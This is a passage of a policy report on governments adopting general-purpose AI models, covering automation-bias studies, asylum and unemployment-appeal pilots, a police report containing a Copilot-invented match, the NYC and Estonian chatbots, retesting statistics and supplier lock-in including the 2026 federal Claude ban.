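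Few agencies have measured what happens when AI advice is wrong, but Qazi, Ali and colleagues did in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025). They gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose with advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. These doctors scored about 73% on average, compared with 85% for those who got unaltered advice. All 44 had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically, so training alone didn't protect them. The study was small, and errors in half the cases are far more than an office would hope to see.

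Assistance can also improve judgement. Goh, Gallo and colleagues, in *GPT-4 Assistance for Improvement of Physician Performance on Patient Care Tasks* (2025), randomly assigned 92 doctors to work through five cases with or without GPT-4. Doctors who had the model scored 6.5 percentage points higher on decisions about treatment and testing. They also spent about two minutes longer on each case, so the study supports using a model to improve decisions but not to speed them up. GPT-4 alone scored about as well as the doctors who used it, so it is hard to say how much their review added.

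Both medical experiments used models that are now old. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes, but an agency can't infer from this whether its staff will catch the ones that remain.

### When checking means redoing the work

Relins and Birks think the problem is more basic than inattention. With a specialized tool, they argue, an official can decide without checking the software's workings, by adding information the tool lacked and taking its measured error rate into account. A general-purpose model produces the analysis that the official would otherwise have written. To find an error in it, they argue, the official must either already know the correct analysis, which makes the model redundant, or work it out, which repeats the work that the agency wanted to save.

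The first half of this argument leaves out how long writing takes. Someone who has just heard an appeal may know how to decide it and still need two hours to write out the reasons. A draft saves much of that time, and the person can compare it with the conclusion they have already reached.

How quickly a reviewer can check a draft depends on the kind of error. A caseworker can find a quoted sentence in a bank statement within seconds, although the letter that quotes it would have taken an hour to write. Dates, sums and references to court cases are also quick to check, so it is hard to excuse the judges who have signed faulty drafts.

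An omission is much harder to catch, as Ascher warned about summaries of public comments. A caseworker has to read the whole file to notice that a letter left out a medical report supporting the applicant or gave it too little weight. Relins and Birks are right about these errors, which matter most when an official has discretion and has to weigh everything in the file.

Relins and Birks also worry that fluent writing makes reviewers less careful. They cite experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, who tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people and found that training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. A benefits office wouldn't normally train its model to persuade anyone, so that trade-off may not apply. But a colleague's clear, well-organized memo is some evidence that they took care, while a model can write just as smoothly about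 a file it has misread.

An office could keep some of the old protection by having caseworkers read the file and record a provisional view before they open the draft. Page references would help them check individual facts. The model would then save writing time but little reading time.

### Asylum summaries at the Home Office

The British Home Office has tested a model that summarizes asylum interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages or more, for the officials deciding the claims. *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports that in two eight-week pilots in 2024, officials who had summaries spent 23 minutes less per case reviewing transcripts than a comparison group did. The Home Office puts the saving at 32%, which implies about 49 minutes per case with a summary and 72 without. Officials recorded the data themselves, for 334 cases with the tool and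 95 without it.

Technical specialists read every summary before the pilot used it and removed the 9% they found inaccurate or incomplete. Officials then handled those cases in the usual way. This was a sensible precaution, but it also removed the errors that would have tested the officials' own checking. When the department sampled finished decisions, a similar proportion from each group passed its quality review. This suggests that the approved summaries did no obvious harm, but it doesn't show how many of the faulty ones officials would have caught. The 23 minutes also excludes the specialists' time.

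The department looked for over-reliance by interviewing 11 users, none of whom felt that the summary had influenced their decision. This is weak evidence, because a user misled by an omission wouldn't know to report it. In the survey, 23% of users said they weren't fully confident in the summaries.

Officials also had no quick way to check the summaries. To keep the pilot simple, the designers had left out references showing where in the transcript each point came from. Some users said this was why they saved little time. A second tool, which searches the department's policy notes on conditions in asylum seekers' home countries, gave references and required officials to open the full note. It saved an average of 37 minutes per case. The tasks were different, so the comparison can't prove that references saved the extra time, but it does show that a tool can save time even when people have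 to consult the source.

The summary tool came into use on 27 April 2026. A parliamentarian had asked how the department would keep inaccurate or incomplete summaries from reaching caseworkers. In *Asylum* (2026), a written answer, the minister Alex Norris replied that officials must read all the evidence before deciding a claim and that regular quality checks assess whether they considered every document. He said the department was still setting out its arrangements for evaluation and feedback on the tool, and didn't mention specialists reading each summary.

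If the department no longer has specialists do this and the error rate is still 9%, 900 of every 10,000 summaries would reach officials with a flaw. Officials who caught 60% would miss 360, though many of those flaws might not affect the decision. The main protection against this is the rule that officials read all the evidence, but it only works if they follow it, and the time saved raises some doubt about whether they do. An official who reads all 50 pages can still save time if the summary helps them navigate the evidence, but the pilot didn't establish whether people were reading faster or reading less.

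Applicants know what they said in their interviews, so they could spot some mistakes that officials miss. But according to a legal opinion reported by the immigration-law site EIN, the department doesn't share the AI's output with applicants and, as the lawyers understood it, doesn't tell them that it uses AI.

### Unemployment appeals in Nevada

Nevada's employment agency chose to use AI for a task on which the approving officials already have independent information. When someone appeals a decision about unemployment benefits, a referee hears the evidence and writes a ruling. A Google AI system now reads the transcript and documents, looks up the law and drafts the ruling, which the referee must approve. In Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025), Carl Stanfield, the agency's chief information officer, defended a quick check of the draft on the grounds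 that referees had attended the hearing.

Stanfield said the system took two minutes to produce a draft and the referee another three to five minutes to check it. Three to five minutes is probably long enough to see whether the outcome is right, but not to check the draft's account of testimony from a hearing that can last up to five hours. By March 2026 the agency was more cautious. In The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*, a spokesperson said review could add 10 to 30 minutes.

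Whether the system saves time depends on the case. State senator Skip Daly doubted that it would if people still had to review its work. The Nevada Independent's *Nevada agencies eye artificial intelligence to speed jobless claims, DMV queries* reports that writing a ruling by hand took three hours on average. If the draft took five minutes and the review 30, the referee would save nearly two and a half hours. But Stanfield said that a very simple ruling took only 15 minutes, so a five-minute draft and a 10-minute review would save no time.

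The contract required 90% of the system's decisions to be correct, as judged by state workers, and the agency wanted to do somewhat better. At exactly 90%, the system would write 1,000 wrong drafts for every 10,000 appeals, and referees who caught 60% of them would still sign 400. To sign only 50, they would have to catch 95%.

In tests on old appeals, the system sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law, which a referee can catch by looking it up, and sometimes failed to use all the documents, which is harder to notice. Christopher Sewell, the agency's director, said staff had fixed both problems. The agency delayed the launch because the system wasn't accurate enough, which suggests it took the testing seriously.

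The Nevada Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation was less careful in its public claims. Its award entry, *Transforming Public Service* (2025), said that the system had cut decision times by up to 75% and "significantly improved" consistency. The agency gave no error rate and didn't say how often referees had changed a draft. It was still preparing to launch the system in March 2026, so those results can't describe routine use.

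*Speed, Accuracy, and Risk* (2024), a law journal article, describes a process in which a referee either approves a draft or edits it and sends feedback for the agency to investigate. The agency should therefore be able to find out how often referees make changes. But a low rate of edits would be hard to interpret, because it could mean that the drafts were good or that referees had stopped reading them closely. The article also reports scholars' concern that staff might feel pressure to approve decisions hastily.

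Planting errors would help tell these apart. The agency could take old appeals with known outcomes, prepare drafts that cite the wrong law or ignore a document, and have referees review them alongside the files, without telling them which drafts contained errors. This would give the agency an estimate of the share of errors caught, without affecting any claimant. These referees wouldn't have attended the hearings, so they would probably catch fewer errors than in their own cases.

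The agency had begun using the system by September 2026, according to Nevada Current's *Nevada lawmakers propose oversight for state, local agencies using AI* (2026). State senator Dina Neal said nobody had reviewed where the system had failed or where automation bias might have occurred. She wants an audit, and lawmakers plan to consider a bill on government use of AI in the session that starts in February 2027.

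### A football match that never took place

In Birmingham, several layers of officials missed an error that was easy to check. In October 2025, West Midlands Police advised the city's safety advisory group to keep supporters of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv away from a match at Aston Villa. The force's report for the group's meeting on 24 October referred to an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham that had never taken place. In *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups*, Cooke (2026) informed the home secretary that one person had told the police inspectorate the claim came from a search using Microsoft Copilot.

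This was easy to check against a list of West Ham's fixtures, but the report had bypassed the people whose job was to check it, which partly explains the failure. Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary, found that some of the material hadn't gone through the force's intelligence structure, and that the commander responsible for intelligence had no part in preparing the report. Senior officers may also not have known they were reading a model's output. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) refers to evidence that staff had used Copilot without authorization and at first didn't tell the chief constable.

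The advisory group was another possible check. The committee criticized it for not challenging the police, because the disorder at Maccabi's match in Amsterdam a year earlier was central to the police case and a matter of public record. Members of such a group may reasonably assume that the police have verified their own report, just as a senior officer may assume that a junior officer has. More signatures don't help much if each signer assumes the previous one checked.

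It is harder to say how much Copilot affected the outcome. The group had already decided on 16 October to exclude the fans, so the invented match can't have caused that decision. But the group met on the 24th to consider the matter afresh. The Home Affairs Committee saw confidential evidence that some key claims about Amsterdam also came from Copilot, and it found that a police letter of 10 October included information from an AI search.

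People also introduced errors. The report put the number of Dutch police officers deployed in Amsterdam at 5,000, but the Dutch police told inspectors it was 1,200. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, later called the higher figure a "professional assumption". Cooke concluded that confirmation bias had influenced the force's assessment. Officers who expect trouble from a group of fans are less likely to question a false claim that supports their view.

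The force had no good record, so it took a long time to find the source of the invented match. Guildford told the committee on 1 December that the match came from "social media scraping", and on 6 January that it came from a Google search and that the force didn't use AI. He corrected this in a letter six days later, 11 weeks after the advisory group had received the report. The committee concluded that he hadn't intended to mislead it but had shown a "remarkable lack of professional curiosity".

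In August 2026 the police watchdog, the IOPC (2026), said it was investigating Guildford, three officers and a staff member. The staff member allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings, while Guildford may have failed to ensure that the report received enough scrutiny. The IOPC has not yet decided whether anyone has a case to answer. The force had suspended officers' use of Copilot and still had the suspension in place in March, according to Police Oracle's *Police chief ‘absolutely determined’ to learn lessons from Maccabi away fans ban* (2026). The suspension reduces the risk of another invented match, but it wouldn't have stopped the report from bypassing the intelligence team.

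## Testing a replacement and approving it again when the model changes

Officials who review drafts miss some errors, so before relying on software, an office needs to know how many errors it makes. Approval normally rests on a defined task, a set of test cases with known answers, an error rate measured on those cases, and a fixed version of the software. For a tool that scores benefit applications, the approval might record that version 3 wrongly flagged 6% of 2,000 past applications.

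A switch to a general-purpose model weakens all of this. Staff can change the task by typing a different prompt. The old test cases are worth keeping, but a list of correct scores isn't enough to grade a written summary. The old error rate describes software the office no longer uses. An agency can rebuild these parts with enough work, but it has much less control over the version, because the supplier usually decides when to change the model.

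Public-facing chatbots are the clearest case. New York City's MyCity chatbot provides direct evidence of how a city tested a general-purpose model, although it didn't replace a specialized tool. Estonia is switching its chatbot, Bürokratt, from specialized to general-purpose AI, but has published few results.

### Scripted and generated answers

People write all of a scripted chatbot's answers in advance. If there are 300 answers, a lawyer can read and approve all of them. The chatbot may still choose the wrong answer, but it can't give an answer that the lawyer hasn't seen.

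A chatbot built on a language model writes a new answer each time, so officials can't read the answers beforehand. They can approve its instructions and the documents it draws on, then test it on a sample of questions. If testers ask 300 randomly chosen questions and find no wrong answers, the true error rate could still be as high as 1%, by the common rule of thumb of dividing three by the number of questions. New Yorkers asked the MyCity chatbot more than 2,200 questions in July and August 2025, so a 1% error rate would have produced about 22 wrong answers.

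### New York's MyCity chatbot

New York launched the chatbot in September 2023 to answer business owners' questions about city rules. Reporters tested it in early 2024 and found errors besides the advice about workers' tips. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) recounts that the chatbot suggested landlords could discriminate against tenants with federal housing vouchers and businesses could refuse cash, which city law forbids. It also failed to give the correct minimum wage. Anyone could have caught these errors before the launch by checking the chatbot's answers against the rules.

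The city kept the chatbot online after the reports, according to *New York City's AI chatbot* (Offenhartz, 2024). It added disclaimers, improved some answers and appeared to limit the questions the chatbot would answer. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) quotes Kevin Kim, the commissioner responsible for small businesses, telling a panel that government must not lose the public's trust "even one time". On the same recording, a contractor praised Kim's team for always asking how to "get to yes".

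In March 2025 the city expanded the chatbot to cover government services in general. That December, the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) criticized the evidence that the chatbot worked. The technology office gave the auditors a one-page summary of a 2023 test. The summary was too brief to show whether anyone had checked for inaccurate or inconsistent answers.

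The office also said that more than 95% of the chatbot's answers were accurate, but it based this figure on the prompts it recorded, not on all the questions people asked. Using all the questions, the auditors calculated rates between 84.8% and 92.7% for August 2025. The two sides also disagreed about user feedback. Only 70 people rated an answer in July and August, and 50 of them were dissatisfied. Those 50 ratings were 71% of all ratings but covered only about 2% of the questions. Neither figure measures how often the chatbot was wrong, because annoyed users may be more likely to leave a rating and people who believe a wrong answer have no reason to complain.

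The auditors then asked the chatbot the same questions more than once. When they asked about business trash disposal, it first said it had no information, then gave a detailed answer. Writing "nyc" instead of "NYC" could also change the response. Officials replied that generative AI may not always be consistent. A tester who asks each question only once can therefore approve a chatbot that fails when the next person asks the same question.

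Zohran Mamdani, who became mayor in January 2026, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and promised to remove it to save money. By 4 February the city had taken it down, announcing that its "beta test" had ended. Because the chatbot was labeled a beta, the city could offer it to the public for more than two years without declaring it ready.

A law passed in 2025 requires New York City to create an Office of Algorithmic Accountability, which will assess the risks of agencies' tools and handle complaints. The office was due by June 2026, and the city budgeted $1.4 million for six employees. In July, City & State's *Mamdani’s government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026) reported no sign that the office existed.

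### Estonia's Bürokratt

Bürokratt is a network of chatbots on Estonian public agencies' websites. In their typology, Rystrøm and colleagues describe the original version as hand-coded. Apolitical's *Bürokratt*, a case study written with AI assistance, adds that this version used machine learning to interpret questions, although agencies had to teach it a fixed set of questions and answers. Officials could therefore check the answers beforehand, but not which answer the chatbot would give to every possible question.

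The new version of the chatbot uses a language model to interpret the question and write an answer from sources that the agency chooses. Agencies no longer have to train it by hand, which is a large part of its appeal. But when staff wrote and updated the old answers, they had to read what the chatbot would tell people. An agency that gives up this work needs to test the chatbot's answers instead.

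Liutkevičius (2025), who heads a government AI unit, reported in September that the new version of Bürokratt was live on one agency's website and that more than ten other agencies were testing it. He said that it answered only from agencies' own data, avoided made-up answers and had received very good feedback. Restricting the sources makes an answer easier to check, but a model can still misread a correct page. *Artificial Intelligence*, a page on the website of RIA, the Estonian authority that runs Bürokratt, explains that the system passes users to a human when it gets stuck, but this won't help someone who receives a confident wrong answer.

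*Burokratt* (2025), an entry in the OECD's database of AI policies that was updated in November 2026, notes that the project team monitors how many questions receive correct answers, but it gives no percentage and doesn't compare the old and new versions. By March 2026, 22 public services were using Bürokratt.

In November 2026, Estonia's justice and digital ministry assessed popular AI applications and put Bürokratt on a yellow list, according to Äripäev's *Ministeerium* (2026). Silver Traat, who leads AI work at the authority that runs Bürokratt, replied that a yellow rating doesn't mean a system is unsafe or banned.

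### When the supplier changes the model

Suppliers often release several new models a year and eventually switch off the old ones. An agency that connects its own software to a supplier's model can often request a dated version, which the supplier keeps available until a retirement date. If the agency uses a general name instead, the supplier may start sending the agency's prompts to a newer version. Staff who use the supplier's ordinary chatbot website have even less control over which version they get. Agencies can also be forced to change models, as the US State Department was.

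A new model can behave differently in ways that an accuracy test would miss. For example, Chua and Evans found that a DeepSeek model with reasoning training was far more likely to report the hints it had used than one without that training. An office that relies on a model's explanations would therefore need to retest those explanations as well as the model's accuracy.

The agency can also change the system without changing the model, by rewriting its instructions or replacing the documents it uses. New York's technology office kept updating the data behind the MyCity chatbot, and the auditors thought this might explain some of the inconsistent answers. An approval should therefore cover a specific combination of model, instructions and documents, and lapse when any of them changes substantially. Otherwise, an update may go unreviewed, because compliance staff usually get involved when a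 project is new, and an update doesn't look like a new project.

### How many cases a retest needs

Suppose the current version makes a serious error in 2% of cases, and the office wants to know if a new version has raised this to 4%. In an office that decides 10,000 cases a year, this would mean 200 more errors. The number of test cases needed for each version is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

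Here p₁ is the old error rate and p₂ is the new one. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so the test would give a false alarm one time in 20 when the two versions are equally good. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the test would detect a real rise from p₁ to p₂ four times out of five. With error rates of 0.02 and 0.04, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.058 / 0.0004, or about 1,140 cases per version.

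The same formula shows how many cases the office needs to detect a doubling from other starting points:

| Old error rate | New error rate | Cases per version |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | about 200 |
| 5% | 10% | about 430 |
| 2% | 4% | about 1,140 |
| 1% | 2% | about 2,320 |

The better a model is, the more cases it takes to notice that its error rate has doubled.

If an employee needs ten minutes to mark each answer, 1,140 cases take 190 hours. An office that faces four updates a year and keeps its earlier results would spend 760 hours on marking, nearly half of one person's working year. A large agency could staff this for an important decision, but a small council probably could not.

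Testing both versions on the same cases can reduce the number of cases needed. If the new version repeats all the old one's mistakes and adds some of its own, about 390 cases are enough. If the two versions' mistakes are unrelated, the office still needs about 1,140. The office won't know beforehand how much the mistakes overlap.

A smaller test can be falsely reassuring. With 200 cases per version, the office would detect a rise from 2% to 4% only about one time in five, so finding "no significant difference" would be weak evidence that the rate hadn't risen. Checking for bias with a random sample takes even more cases. If a minority group makes up 10% of applicants, the office would need about 11,400 applications to include 1,140 from that group. It could test fewer by selecting more of the group's past applications.

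### Running the old tool and the new model together

In parallel running, a precaution that Birmingham skipped, an office tests a new model on current cases while acting only on the old tool's results. The office hides the new model's output from caseworkers so that it can't influence them.

Suppose both systems decide whether to flag each of 1,000 applications, and they disagree on 100. Reviewers conclude that the model was right in 60 of these cases and the old tool in 40, so the model made 20 fewer errors. But if both systems were also wrong about another 30 applications, examining the disagreements would not reveal those errors. The true error rates would be 7% for the model and 9% for the old tool, rather than 4% and 6%. Reviewers also need to check a random sample of the agreements, especially if past decisions contained a bias that both systems may have picked up.

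Some comparisons are harder. A scripted chatbot may have no answer to compare for many of the questions a language model will attempt. If the old tool produced a score and the model writes a summary, the office has to turn both into the same kind of decision before comparing them.

Parallel running also can't show how caseworkers will behave once they see the model's output. They may trust a persuasive summary more than they trusted a score, and the office can discover this only by testing people and software together. A trial in spring may miss problems that arise with winter applications. The results apply only to the version the office tested. When a supplier releases a new version, the office can compare it with the old one only until the supplier retires the old one.

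### What published benchmarks leave out

Agencies may hope to avoid all this work by relying on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing models. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, examined more than 1,300 papers to see whether any benchmark for AI agents met the needs of public bodies. Drawing on research in public administration, they argued that a good benchmark should:

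- test tasks that form a process, with later steps depending on earlier ones
- use realistic tasks and data
- cover work that public bodies do, or work with the same legal and procedural demands
- report what the agent costs to run
- report fairness, such as whether performance differs between groups

They used a language model to classify the papers and checked its classifications against 54 papers they had labelled themselves. No benchmark met all the criteria. About 21% of the papers reported cost and 2% reported fairness, but only one paper reported both. Eight benchmarks tested a process relevant to the public sector, in fields such as courts, logistics and security. The fields they list do not include welfare benefits.

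The researchers were confident in this result partly because the model generally approved more papers than they did. But for public-sector relevance, the model approved 15% of papers and the researchers approved 24%, so it may have missed some suitable benchmarks. The main result probably still holds, because so few papers reported both cost and fairness, and the model's judgments on those two criteria matched the researchers' well.

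Requiring one benchmark to meet every criterion is strict, since an agency could find out the cost from its own trial. The researchers treat the criteria as a guide to how much an agency can learn from a benchmark, and accept that more general benchmarks are informative too. But even an excellent benchmark wouldn't include the agency's own instructions and documents. A high score on a general benchmark wouldn't have shown whether the MyCity chatbot would state New York's rule on cash payments correctly. The language an agency works in also matters. The Institute of the Estonian Language ranks models on their Estonian and has found that simpler and cheaper ones often do worse, according to the Estonian Government's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents*.

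### The cost of refusing an update

An office that finds retesting too expensive may prefer to keep the version it has approved. But new models are generally more capable than the ones they replace, so keeping the old one can also harm people. If the current version makes errors in 4% of cases and the new one in 2%, an office with 10,000 cases a year makes about 50 extra errors for every three months it delays. Changes to a system can improve its accuracy, as they did for GOV.UK Chat during development. The office can also refuse updates only until the supplier retires the old version, and it may then have to change in a hurry.

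However, a model that is better on average can be worse at a particular office's task, so the office still needs some test of its own. It could start with 200 random cases, which would usually reveal a jump in the error rate from 2% to 10%, and add every past case the system got wrong. If the new version passes, the office could use it for a small share of live cases and have staff mark those until the total reaches 1,140. This would expose some applicants to a model the office hadn't fully tested, so it is suitable only where staff can correct a mistake before it costs someone their income. For more serious decisions, the office should finish the test in the background while the old version is still available.

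## Procurement, lock-in and the power to demand safeguards

An agency needs leverage over its supplier to get a copy of its logs or time to test an update. The threat to switch suppliers provides some, but lock-in weakens that threat, because leaving costs so much that the buyer stays on worse terms. Auditors have measured lock-in in conventional software. In 2026 the US government abruptly ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, which tested lock-in for general-purpose models. Those agencies replaced one general-purpose model with another, so their experience is only an analogy for giving up a specialized tool.

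### When leaving pays

An agency that looks only at cost should leave its supplier when:

yearly gain × years remaining > one-off cost of leaving

The yearly gain is the money a rival would save the agency, plus the value of any better service. The years remaining are how long the agency expects that gain to last. Suppose a benefits office could save $60,000 a year by moving to a rival model and expects to use it for three years, for a total gain of $180,000. With invented figures, its costs of leaving might be:

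| Item | Why it costs money | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and workflows | Staff wrote them around one model's habits and must adjust them | $50,000 |
| Stored data | Somebody must export old conversations and files in a usable form | $20,000 |
| Training | Staff must learn what the new model does badly | $40,000 |
| Security approval | Specialists must clear the new product for confidential files | $40,000 |
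| Re-testing | The office must measure the new model's errors on its own cases | $50,000 |
| **Total** | | **$200,000** |

The office stays with its supplier, although the rival is better value. The supplier could charge almost $67,000 a year ($200,000 divided by three) more than an equally good competitor without losing the contract. For the same reason, it could refuse to hand over its logs.

Rapid progress in AI can strengthen or weaken the case for switching. A much better rival increases the yearly gain. But if the office expects another model to overtake that rival within a year, it can count on only $60,000 and has even less reason to switch.

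In this example, the cost of re-testing keeps the office with its current supplier. Without that cost, switching would take $150,000 and the office would do it. A test that protects applicants from a worse model therefore also protects the current supplier from competition, and an office that badly wants to leave has a reason to skip the test.

The office can ease this conflict by keeping its test cases. Suppose $40,000 of the $50,000 pays for collecting past applications and agreeing on the right answers, and the other $10,000 pays for marking the new model's output. Once the test set exists, leaving the supplier costs $160,000 and is worth it. The office needs the set even if it stays, because its current supplier will also change the model. It should store the set somewhere the supplier doesn't control.

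Specialized suppliers also lock buyers in, sometimes more tightly than general-purpose ones. The maker of COMPAS kept the tool's weights secret, so a court that changed suppliers could not have taken the scoring method with it. Birmingham had customized its SAP software so heavily that moving to a standard product meant rebuilding functions it relied on. Several companies sell general-purpose models that accept the same prompts, though the prompts may work less well on some. Switching from specialized AI to a general-purpose model could therefore give an agency more bargaining power while weakening its other safeguards.

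### Lock-in that auditors have measured

The best American evidence comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. For *Cloud Computing* (2024), GAO interviewed officials from six randomly selected agencies, and those at five had encountered restrictive licences, meaning supplier practices that hinder an agency's use of its software in the cloud.

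Four agencies paid more as a result. Suppliers made three of them buy licences again for software they already had. Three agencies had less choice of cloud supplier or design. At one agency, a contractor had moved the agency's data into a supplier's cloud, and when the contract ended, the contractor demanded payment before the agency could regain ownership of the data. If the data had been a benefits model's logs, the agency would have had to pay to recover its audit trail.

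None of the six agencies had complete guidance on spotting and reducing these risks. GAO found that they had not fully assigned responsibility for the problem and did not consider it a priority. Six agencies are too few to show how common restrictive licences are across the government. GAO also relied largely on officials' accounts, which it checked against documents where it could.

The sixth agency, the Office of Personnel Management, reported no restrictive licences. But according to FedScoop, it had "effectively locked itself into" one cloud provider by moving its applications and services there. A buyer can therefore become locked in even if the supplier imposes no unfair terms.

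Agencies have been slow to respond to such findings. After a similar audit in 2023, GAO recommended that the Defense Department update its guidance on restrictive licences. The department agreed, but as of January 2025 it planned to address the remaining gaps by the end of June 2026, according to GAO.

In July 2025 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority found that Amazon and Microsoft each held roughly 30% to 40% of the country's cloud infrastructure market. It concluded that technical barriers and charges for moving data out discouraged customers from switching, and that Microsoft's licensing put rival cloud providers at a disadvantage.

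These findings concern conventional software and cloud services, not language models, but they still matter for offices that get a language model through the same suppliers. An agency that already keeps its documents and email with Microsoft can turn on Copilot without moving them, while a rival's assistant would need a new connection and security review.

The federal inventory of AI uses can't show whether this has locked agencies in, because each entry records that an agency uses a product but not what it would cost to stop. Copilot had 102 entries in 2025, less than 3% of the total, and Government Executive counted another 25 for Claude, most of them at the State Department and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS).

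### The one-dollar offers

Predictions of lock-in to general-purpose models centre on OneGov, a programme in which the General Services Administration (GSA), the federal government's central buyer, negotiates prices for all agencies. In August 2025 the GSA announced that each agency could have ChatGPT for $1 (GSA, 2025). Later that month it announced offers for Claude, also at $1 (GSA, 2025), and for Google's Gemini at $0.47 per agency (GSA, 2025).

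By May 2026, agencies had placed more than 120 orders, giving about 3.4 million people access to AI tools, according to FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026). Low prices don't explain all of the demand. GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) shows that reported uses of generative AI at 11 agencies rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024, before the offers began.

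Jessica Tillipman, who studies government procurement law at George Washington University, warned in a March 2026 paper that a nominal price hides later costs. She predicted "behavioral" lock-in, in which people face no technical barrier to switching but stay because switching is a nuisance. She said in a webinar that she would cry if she had to delete her own Claude account with her projects in it. In the paper, she also predicted that agencies would lose their leverage when contracts came up for renewal.

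The first renewals came that autumn:

| Model | Original price | Terms after the original offer |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | $1 per agency | 50% off use, from October 2026 to the end of 2028 |
| Claude | $1 | Extended to the end of October 2026, then 40% off use |
| Gemini | $0.47 per agency | Extended twice at a nominal price, now until 28 February 2027 |

Agencies now pay for ChatGPT and Claude by the token, so the bill depends on how much text they process. GSA said the ChatGPT agreement has no minimum order or spending commitment, and FedScoop's *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* adds that OpenAI waived a monthly fee of $15 per user. Claude's new terms have no minimum purchase either, according to FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (2026). *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* (Will, 2026) reports that Google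 extended its existing deal, which postpones the pricing question for Gemini.

These terms are better than Tillipman's warning might suggest. Agencies kept large discounts and can stop buying without a penalty for unused licences. But the new prices are almost certainly higher than $1 for any agency that uses the models heavily, and no published figures show by how much. A percentage discount also offers limited protection, because the supplier can raise the base price unless the contract caps it.

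Charging by use also makes budgeting harder. The research firm Gartner told agencies and companies to expect unpredictable costs because suppliers don't explain clearly how they count and bill tokens. Tracy Woo of Forrester, another research firm, pointed out that a few heavy users can account for much of the bill. Checking the model also becomes a visible expense, because an auditor who runs a stored prompt 100 times pays for 100 answers. A manager looking for savings might cut those runs before cutting anything that staff use.

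### Ordering Claude out of federal agencies

On 27 February 2026 President Trump directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, although locked-in buyers supposedly can't drop a supplier. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also ordered his department to label the company a supply-chain risk. The dispute began in negotiations over putting Claude, Anthropic's model, on a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon wanted to use the model for any lawful purpose, while Anthropic insisted on excluding mass domestic surveillance and lethal autonomous weapons. The law firm Wiley gives this account in *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* (2026).

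Several agencies, including HHS and the Office of Personnel Management, were already using or testing Claude, Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026) reported that day. GSA removed Anthropic from its shared AI platform and its main purchasing schedule, according to the law firm Goodwin (2026).

The best-documented change was at the State Department, whose internal chatbot, StateChat, had been running on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Nextgov/FCW's *State offloads Claude as underpinning model in flagship StateChat* reports that the department switched StateChat to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and told employees who had built customized assistants on Claude to move them to another approved model by 6 March, a week after the directive.

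The successor was less up to date. According to an internal document, StateChat's data now ran only to May 2024, while an anonymous source told Nextgov/FCW that the data behind the Claude version had run to June 2025. A diplomat could notice the difference, because Bashar al-Assad fled Syria in December 2024 and a model relying on data from that May would still describe him as the country's president unless it looked up something newer. An accuracy test made up of questions about earlier events would miss this kind of error.

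The department said it was taking all necessary steps to comply, but it did not say publicly whether anyone tested GPT-4.1 on the department's own work before the change, or what happened to the logs of conversations with Claude. The testing and the handling of the logs may both have gone well. But one employee would need about five weeks for each use to mark enough answers to detect a doubling of a 2% error rate. Five employees could have done this in the week available, but a department with many uses would have needed several teams of that size.

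HHS cut off access to Claude on the Monday after the directive and told staff to move to its other approved tools, including ChatGPT and Gemini, so most employees had an alternative ready. NOTUS's *HHS Tells Employees to Stop Using Anthropic's Claude* quotes an employee of HHS's Food and Drug Administration (FDA) who considered Claude irreplaceable for scientific reviews. The agency had spent a year training reviewers to write prompts, and the employee said the decision would "wipe out 18 months of efforts". This is one anonymous person's estimate, but it describes work on prompts and training that a price comparison leaves out.

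The FDA's own assistant, Elsa, changed more gradually. It already offered both Claude and Gemini, so the agency could announce that Gemini would become the main model and encourage employees to try it while Claude was still available. An agency-built wrapper like this makes it easier to leave a vendor, because employees keep the same tool when the model changes.

Removing an approved tool can also push staff towards unapproved ones. FedScoop cites a Thomson Reuters study in which 27% of government professionals reported using AI that their organization had not approved. Nobody has shown that the ban increased this at HHS, but an employee who switched to a personal account would have left their prompts out of the department's records.

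### How much the test revealed

The State Department replaced a general-purpose model in just over a week, which is evidence against strong claims that agencies cannot stop using one. Birmingham, by contrast, was still repairing its finance system nearly four years after changing software.

However, a fast switch can still have serious drawbacks. The directive required agencies to leave whether or not the benefits outweighed the drawbacks. Some of these drawbacks fell on employees, who lost time and had to use weaker tools, and those losses don't appear on any invoice. Agencies may also have moved quickly by skipping tests they would normally have run.

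A federal court in California blocked the directives on 26 March, and GSA restored Anthropic's products to their earlier status on 3 April, five weeks after the President's order. An agency that removed Claude and then brought it back changed models twice, and each change called for a fresh approval.

By the summer, the Federal Communications Commission had placed an order for Claude, and the Energy Department's top technology official was saying that "everybody wants" it, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026).

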